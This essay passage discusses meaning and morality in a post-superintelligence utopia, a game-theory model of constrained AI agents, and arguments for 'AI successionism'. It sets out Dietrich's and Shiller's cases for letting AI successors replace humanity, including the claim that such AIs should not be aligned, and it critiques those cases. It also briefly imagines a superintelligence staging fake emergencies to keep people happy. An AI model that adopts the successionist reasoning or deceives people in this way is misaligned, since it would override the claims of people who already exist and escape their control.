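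In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the more general complaint that Bostrom describes what would please people much like himself, and says little about honour or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly to many earlier societies. Hanson also doubts that people like us would stay rich and in control of such a world for long.

### Loving the good without producing it

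The hardest objection to Bostrom comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. On Metz's theory, as Hammerton presents it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. A doctor who cures patients meets this condition, but if machines would have cured them anyway, her efforts add nothing. In a solved world, no one's efforts would add anything.

Bostrom accepts that life in utopia would fail Metz's test, but he asks why a person must produce the good to have a meaningful life. She could be virtuous and could love and appreciate the good things around her, and utopia would give her more of them to love. In his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. She can have such a purpose by producing value, but also by loving what is good.

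Bostrom's answer is plausible in some cases. A monk who spends his life in prayer may do little for anyone, yet many people would still call his life meaningful. The answer is less plausible when love normally leads to action. Someone who says she loves justice, but would do nothing if she saw an innocent man punished, does not love it very much. In utopia, machines would prevent the injustice, so she would never need to act. Her love could still be real if she would act when necessary, just as a lifeguard can be a good one on a day when nobody needs rescuing. But a lifeguard who went forty years without a rescue might reasonably wonder what the job had been for. Bostrom's answer preserves her capacity for moral agency, and some of its exercise in how she feels and what she attends to, but gives up most of its effect.

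Hammerton also criticizes Bostrom for suggesting that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. Suppose a good life today scores 6 for experience and 6 for meaning, while a life in utopia scores 10 and 3. Utopia scores higher, 13 to 12, if the two count equally, but today's life scores higher, 18 to 16, if meaning counts double. Hammerton adds that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, and does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals. Both criticisms are fair, although settling them is less necessary in a book meant to explore the subject than in one that recommends building such a world.

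### Is it enough to feel useful?

If people could alter their own minds, they could remove the feeling of pointlessness. The writer Calum Chace discusses an example that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs, and he has carved hundreds of thousands. He is never bored, but Bostrom says his life is still boring, because whether a life is interesting depends on more than how it feels.

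Nozick's experience machine supports the same distinction. He thought people would refuse to plug in partly because they want to do things, not just seem to do them, and partly because they want contact with a reality that nobody designed for them. A woman in the machine might feel that she had saved a village from a flood, though the village didn't exist and she was floating in a tank.

People's refusal may partly reflect a preference for whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the story by asking students to imagine they had been in the machine all along. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected. When told they were really prisoners, 87% did. So Nozick's example is weaker than it first appears. Still, about half the students in the first case were willing to give up everything they knew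 for a real life they knew nothing about, which would be odd if they cared only about how their lives felt.

In Bostrom's utopia, unlike in the machine, two people playing golf really do hit the ball, one of them really wins, and Maya's speech really pleases her brother. Artificial purposes can therefore satisfy a person who wants to do things, as long as she knows they are artificial. It would be much worse if a superintelligence deceived people by staging emergencies for them to solve, keeping them happy by making them feel that others depended on them when nobody did. Amodei describes another bad possibility, in which an AI watches someone constantly and tells her what to do and say, giving her a "good" life without freedom or pride in her achievements. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he thinks people should keep the choice to do some things themselves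 even when AI would do them more efficiently.

### Needing one another

Bostrom's best examples rely on other people, so it matters whether people would still care about one another. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts that the greatest effects of AI will come from tools that serve human interests too well, and that they will eat away at people's dependence on each other. The worry for morality runs roughly as follows:

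1. People learn to be patient, trustworthy and kind largely because they need other people, who would otherwise avoid them.
2. AI will meet many of these needs better than other people can.
3. People will therefore need one another less.
4. So they will have less reason to learn to care for one another, and many will not learn.

Premise 2 already has some support. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast, mentioned a friend who would rather discuss her problems with an AI than with some of her other friends, though she still preferred talking to him. Users don't need to be patient with a machine that is always available and never gets tired. A teenager who took every problem to it might get excellent advice but never learn to listen to other people's problems.

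Premise 1 is only partly true. Parents love babies who can do nothing for them, and people often stay devoted to friends who are too ill to help anyone. Depending less on each other also hasn't made people obviously colder so far. Pensions, insurance and hospitals have taken over much of what families and neighbours once did, yet Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues (2021) found that several kinds of help for strangers, such as donating blood and giving money, were more common in countries where people were better off and happier. People who don't have to rely on relatives may have more attention for those outside their family. This evidence is limited, however, because those countries still run on human work, so their citizens depend on many strangers even if they rarely think about it.

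Children are the more serious concern, as new doctors were with moral deskilling. Adults who had learned to care about others might keep doing so out of habit and affection. A child whose machine companion settled every quarrel and never needed a turn with the toys would have fewer chances to learn. Parents could leave children to work some things out among themselves, but they would have to see the point of it, and letting the machine step in would often be easier.

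### Moral life when nobody is in need

In a solved world, nobody would be hungry or need rescuing from a fire, so much of what people now admire would disappear, though helping people in need is only one part of morality. The rescuers would lose something, but the people who would have been hungry or burned would gain much more, so Pope Leo's point about compassion and limits does not justify keeping people in danger.

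People would still have promises to keep, because they often promise to do something themselves. If Maya has told a friend that she will come to hear her play, she can't keep her word by sending a perfect robot copy of herself. She might be tempted to stay at home with something more entertaining, and that temptation would be stronger in a world with many more pleasures than ours.

Some things would always be scarce, so questions of fairness would remain. Only one person can captain a team or live in a particular house by the sea, and nobody can give full attention to ten friends at once. People would also have to make rules for living together, including rules about who may alter their own minds and how far. Machines could advise them on all of this, but whether citizens still had a real say would depend on the institutions they had kept.

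Loyalty might become harder and more valuable. Today people stay with a tiresome old friend partly because new friends are difficult to find. If anyone could immediately have a charming and attentive companion, staying would show more clearly that they valued the friend for his own sake, though many people might discover that they did not.

People with every comfort could still lie to one another, break confidences and be cruel, so there would still be wrongs to forgive. Astral Codex Ten asks how anyone could atone in a world where people can edit out their own sinfulness. The edit would change what a wrongdoer does next, and perhaps it should, but it would not undo what he has already done. If Martin had his resentment removed, his brother David would be safer, but Martin would still have planned to poison him, and only David could decide whether to forgive that.

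## Selection, replacement and the loss of human values

Bostrom's utopia works only if the people in it still care about things like friendship, beauty and keeping their word. Those values could disappear even as the world grew richer and more capable. People or machines that lacked them could outcompete those that had them, without anyone intending it. People could also give them up by choice, by handing the world over to successors they considered better than themselves.

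### When competition decides

Bostrom discussed the unplanned route in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He thinks evolution may have led from bacteria to humans by luck, rather than because it tends towards more valuable forms of life, as many people assume. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and our ancestors' love of music, jokes and one another either helped them reproduce or did not hinder them too much. Under different conditions, the same traits could be a handicap.

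He imagines a future in which minds can run as software and copy themselves, so the time children take to grow up no longer limits the speed of evolution. In one scenario, these minds gradually hand over their mental tasks to specialised programs that do them more cheaply, until no conscious being is left. The economy would still produce astonishing technology, but nobody would enjoy it. In another, the most successful minds remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

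People who disliked this could not stop it just by refusing to join in. Suppose beings who spend part of their income on hobbies own 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to beings who reinvest everything, and it grows by 3% a year. After about 470 years the second group would own half of everything, and after 1,000 years more than 99%, without having attacked or cheated anyone.

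Bostrom argues that under such conditions only worldwide coordination could preserve what we value. This would require what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could tax the beings who only work, or limit how often they copy themselves. A single country that tried this would fall behind the others. But a body with that much power could also impose terrible values on everyone. Bostrom describes these futures as possibilities, not predictions.

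His argument assumes that play, love and consciousness are competitive disadvantages, but there are reasons to doubt this. Play teaches skills, and curiosity leads to discoveries. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently intelligent mind, in which case competition could not remove it. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that even a conscience can benefit the person who has one, because other people prefer to deal with someone who can't bring herself to cheat.

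These objections show that competition would probably preserve something that serves the same functions as these traits, but not that it would preserve the traits themselves. Bostrom suggests, for example, that much human art and humour may have served to show off abilities that were hard to fake. Software minds could prove their abilities by letting others inspect them, so they would not need the art. A conscience might also become unnecessary if people could prove their honesty by using a machine that could not cheat.

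### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, work out what might happen to people's values if such machines existed. In their model, people meet at random and play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (T) and the cooperator earns 0 (S).

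Some people are selfish and always defect if they can. The others are "conditional cooperators", who get extra satisfaction worth 3 (b) when both sides cooperate, so that mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them instead of 3. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 6*p* to her and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when *p* reaches

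(P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0) / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2.

If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they all defect, and everyone earns 1. The conditional cooperators would like to cooperate, but they don't trust one another enough.

Ao and Wu then let each player choose one of two AI agents to act for them. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each player sees which AI the other has chosen before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate with anyone who uses the moral AI, because she knows it cannot defect. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and defect against everybody.

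The first person to adopt the moral AI gets 6 whenever she meets a conditional cooperator and 0 whenever she meets a selfish person. Without it, she would get 1 each time. She therefore gains from adopting it if conditional cooperators make up more than (P − S) / (R + b − S), or one sixth, of the population. When their share is between one sixth and one half, the moral AI makes cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

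In a population of 1,000 with 300 conditional cooperators, the model implies that 160 adopt the moral AI. The other 140 do better by waiting for someone else to commit first. Average earnings, excluding the extra satisfaction, are as follows:

| Group | Without AI | With the moral AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 160 cooperators who use the moral AI | 1 | 0.90 |
| 140 cooperators who use the unconstrained AI | 1 | 1.32 |
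| 700 selfish people | 1 | 1.64 |

The 160 accept lower earnings because they value cooperating, but their commitment benefits selfish people most. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 30% towards one sixth, and use of the moral AI falls towards zero. By the end, nearly everyone is defecting and earning about 1 again, as before the AI existed, but just over half as many people would like to cooperate.

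In this scenario, the mix of people changes but each person's values stay the same, whereas moral deskilling would change individuals. A study that followed the moral AI's users for a year could therefore find that they behaved admirably and still miss the harm.

Making the moral AI less reliable would not prevent the decline in cooperators. If its constraint failed 10% of the time, their share would fall slightly further, to about 15.5%, because the occasional chance to defect would keep the AI attractive for longer. If people could identify each other's AI only 80% of the time, the share would fall less, to about 21%, because a commitment is worth less when others may not notice it.

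A right to refuse makes a bigger difference. If people can walk away after seeing the other side's AI, there is a stable outcome in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people must then adopt it too, everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer. But refusal also allows other stable outcomes in which selfish people still earn more than cooperators, and none in which cooperators earn more. The right to refuse weakens Bostrom's claim that only a central authority could help, since people could protect themselves by choosing whom to deal with. They would still have to settle on the same rule, perhaps through a marketplace that admitted only constrained AI agents.

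This is a theoretical result, and nobody has observed it happening. Real people usually deal with the same partners many times and hear about cheats, which favours cooperators. They also learn values from parents, teachers and friends, who may not be the richest people. The model is most plausible for brief dealings between strangers' AI agents, and even there its results depend on how quickly success changes what people value. Still, it shows that a technology can improve behaviour while making the values behind it rarer.

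### The case for better successors

Other writers think the end of humanity could be a moral achievement. Sigal Samuel's 2026 Vox report, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes a symposium on this idea attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Supporters of "AI successionism" think that AI systems could become morally better than us, and that it would then be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values.

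The philosopher Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, gives an early version of the argument:

1. People have a duty to become more moral, although they have no duty to get better at mathematics or music.
2. Becoming more moral means realising that other beings matter just as one does oneself. Dietrich calls this the "Copernican turn", because it resembles the discovery that the Earth is not the centre of the universe.
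3. Evolution has left humans with strong preferences for their own kin and group, so they will never complete the turn.
4. People could build machines that kept what is good about humanity, including art and science, and that completed the turn at once.
5. So people should build these machines and then bring about their own extinction.

Premise 3 is a stronger version of Persson and Savulescu's claim about human moral limitations. It has the same weakness, since upbringing and institutions may still greatly change an evolved tendency. Dietrich himself points out that whole societies came to reject slavery.

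The step to the conclusion is weaker still, because even if people ought to build better machines, it doesn't follow that they ought to disappear afterwards. Dietrich says that our existence would then be pointless at best and harmful at worst. But a child doesn't lose her reason to live when she meets someone kinder than she is, and a being that had completed the Copernican turn would think that humans mattered. Dietrich himself says that the machines would not kill us. They could stop people from harming one another and other animals, or help them to improve.

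Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes a more careful case, which relies less on human wickedness and more on the quality of future lives:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally important feature that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
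3. These beings could therefore have much better lives than humans, and would use land, energy and materials more efficiently.
4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively small, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost would be small.
6. So, once such beings are possible, people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to them.

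Shiller rules out force and suicide. He suggests that each generation might have fewer children than the one before, and that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He accepts that people may have a right to have children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but does not insist that it is a duty.

Shiller defends premise 4 by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain. A different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer in 2200 would not have existed without the pollution. If their lives are worth living, the pollution has not made any of them worse off. Ruining the climate must therefore be wrong because it means choosing a future with lower well-being when a better one was available.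 Shiller thinks it is then hard to explain why we should give up a small gain to avoid a worse future but need not make a small sacrifice to bring about a much better one.

One can accept the duty about the climate without accepting premise 4. Perhaps we owe future people, whoever they are, a decent world, without having to replace them with happier beings. Shiller answers that most policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, hardly anything would be permissible. But good effects can count for something, yet less than bad ones and not enough to justify ending humanity.

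Shiller also considers whether human imperfections make our lives better. He agrees that a life needs obstacles but replies, much as Bostrom and Ord would, that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles did them good. He also responds to those who value humanity for the variety it adds, arguing that artificial beings could be far more varied and that small communities of humans could survive for variety's sake. Because he allows for such communities, his argument does not strictly require human extinction.

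### The claims of people who already exist

The loss is greater than Premise 5 implies. A woman who spends her life recording a dying language or planting an oak wood usually hopes that people will enjoy the results after she dies. If she learned that hers was the last generation, her work might seem much less worthwhile, even if she lived in perfect comfort. Artificial successors could make up for some of this if they cared about the language and the wood, but she might still want her own grandchildren to walk there.

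It is unclear how much weight that preference should have. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people may favour human beings simply because they are human. G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. He thought we might have good reason to keep the Great Pyramid even if we could build a finer one only by demolishing it. Cohen thought the same about humanity, and said he would not want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of the package we cherish.

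Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test Williams's view by imagining a burning building. One room holds a human who will never regain consciousness, and another holds a kind alien who can think and feel as we do. They think we should save the alien if there is time to save only one, so belonging to the human species can't be what matters most. But if the human is also a conscious person, saving the human seems permissible. They suggest that this partiality could rest on the history that humans share only with one another, as a family's history may justify its attachment to an old table. They think the reasons for this partiality are weak and that other duties can easily outweigh them.

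*Why I am not a successionist* defends partiality more bluntly. It compares preferring humans to preferring one's own relatives, and calls the preference "hardwired". The comparison with family is helpful, but the appeal to biology is not, because hostility to foreigners may be hardwired too.

Weak partiality may be enough against Shiller, though, because the burning building is a poor model of his proposal. The alien already exists and will die if nobody saves it, whereas Shiller's artificial beings do not exist, so none of them would die if people decided not to create them. Existing people, by contrast, have plans and attachments that replacement would damage. In a similar spirit, a participant in *Alignment and succession* says that people may go on living and holding power even if someone has proved another arrangement "more optimal". Another participant asks whether AI companies could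 use the same reasoning to ignore their critics and protect their business. They could not reasonably do so, because a right to protect one's own life does not include a right to endanger everyone else's.

Replacing humanity by consent would also be difficult, because humanity would continue even if only one person in ten chose to have children. Shiller's respect for people's choices therefore makes extinction very unlikely, and anyone determined to bring it about would have to override those choices. A few companies that built successors without asking anyone would not be carrying out his proposal.

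The balance would change once artificial beings existed, because they might have strong claims of their own. Conklin (2023) discusses "superbeneficiaries", AI systems whose interests would be greater than ours in quality or number, and argues that people are obliged not to create them because they would endanger both humanity and themselves. If she is right, people should settle the question before creating any such systems, because afterwards there might be no fair way to put humans first.

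### Successors who feel nothing

Shiller's first premise requires the successors to be conscious. If they were not, nobody would enjoy the better lives that humanity had made way for. This is a real possibility on Semler's view that a machine could be a moral agent without feeling anything. Such successors might reason flawlessly about justice when the only beings left to treat justly were nonhuman animals.

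Dietrich considers it virtually certain that any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, because humans are intelligent machines made of flesh and they are conscious. But the human case shows only that one kind of intelligent machine is conscious, and other kinds may not be. Shiller is more cautious and accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious.

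The argument for replacing humans with artificial beings can hold even if it is uncertain whether those beings are conscious. If a human life has a value of 1, and an artificial life has a value of 5 if it is conscious and 0 if it is not, replacement has the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness is above 20%. A stronger objection is that replacement would be permanent. If people created artificial beings and stayed alive, they could keep studying them and change their plans if they found that the beings weren't conscious. Waiting would lose some value if the artificial lives were better, but that loss would be small compared with the loss of everyone who can feel.

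### How fragile value is

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that successors might lack many things besides consciousness, and that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He does not object to strange beings with purposes we could never understand, but he thinks the future would be dull if people gave up control of it.

He gives three examples in which one missing value ruins the rest. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend or made a discovery, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them.

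Whether losing one value would ruin the future depends on how values combine. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, happiness, variety, truth and friendship. A future that is perfect except for having no variety gets 4 out of 5 if the scores are added, but 0 if they are multiplied. Consciousness seems to multiply, since happiness and friendship are worth little if no one feels them. Humour seems closer to adding, since a world without jokes would be worse but still worth something. Yudkowsky makes a similarly limited claim, that losing any one of several values would destroy the value of the future.

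Yudkowsky also has to show that other minds would probably lack these values. In the discussion of his essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Other critics of the essay argue that a dislike of repetition is useful to almost any intelligent being, because exploring helps it to reach its goals. Yudkowsky answers that exploration eventually stops being useful. A machine that wanted the best meal in a city might try 50 restaurants and then always go to the same one, whereas people want variety even when they know which restaurant is best. In the discussion, he thought it very likely that evolved aliens would feel something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely that they would want novelty as we do, and unlikely that they would have a sense of humour. He gave lower odds on the first two for an AI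 that had ended up with a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

This argument weakens Dietrich's position more than Shiller's. Dietrich expects intelligent machines to extend their concern to everyone almost automatically, but a paperclip-making machine could understand that people suffer and still have no reason to care. Shiller assumes that designers could choose what their creations' minds are like, and the creations in his examples fall in love and write novels, so they inherit a great deal from us. Fragility still matters for his proposal, because an almost correct design might be worthless and its designers would not be there to fix it.

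Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of a 2025 series by the philosopher William MacAskill, takes a related view of human-led futures, concluding that they could fall far short of the best possible future even with abundance, no obvious catastrophe, and everyone alive today getting most of what they want for themselves. An uncomfortable implication, which the essay spells out, is that if nearly all futures that seem good achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, a 60% chance of a near-ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed future that seemed wonderful. Someone who cares about existing people has good reason to refuse that gamble, because it risks all their lives for a gain that most of them would never miss.

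### Telling progress from loss

Even if value is fragile, values can change for the better, as they did when people rejected slavery. Yudkowsky argues that calling a change an improvement requires a standard, and that the standards we have are in human minds. People can criticise any one of their values, but only by relying on their other values.

One participant in the discussion of his essay said that evolution gave people conflicting values, and that moral progress partly consists in noticing and resolving the conflicts. For example, someone who hates foreigners but also believes in fairness may realize that she can't keep both. If she gives up the hatred, she does so for the sake of fairness, which she already cared about. Another participant asked whether people who got rid of their hostility to outsiders would also lose their special concern for friends and family. If so, the change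 would be partly progress and partly loss.

How a value disappears also matters. In a hypothetical example, people in two towns stop envying their richer neighbours over fifty years. In the first town, they talk about envy and decide that it makes them miserable, but they keep complaining about unfair wages. In the second, people who object to unfairness lose their jobs and move away, leaving those who never minded. A survey about envy would give the same result in both towns. But the first town's earlier inhabitants could understand and perhaps approve of how it changed, while the second town has lost its sense of justice without anyone changing their mind. The cooperators in Ao and Wu's model disappear in much the same way as the second town's objectors.

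The cause of a change in values doesn't determine whether the change is good. People can give up sound values because of clever arguments, and competition can happen to spread kindness. But when people change their values for reasons, their children can examine those reasons and reject them if they were bad. If a value dies out because the people who held it were less successful, there may eventually be nobody left who misses it, and there may be no reasons for later generations to examine.

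This makes extinction an especially bad way to pursue moral progress. Dietrich's machines would care about every being equally, and they might regard a mother's special love for her child as a failure to complete the Copernican turn. Many people would say the machines had failed to understand love. If humans and machines coexisted, they could argue about it, and each might learn something. If humanity had already died out to make room for the machines, the machines' view would prevail even if it were wrong, because no humans would be left to dispute it.
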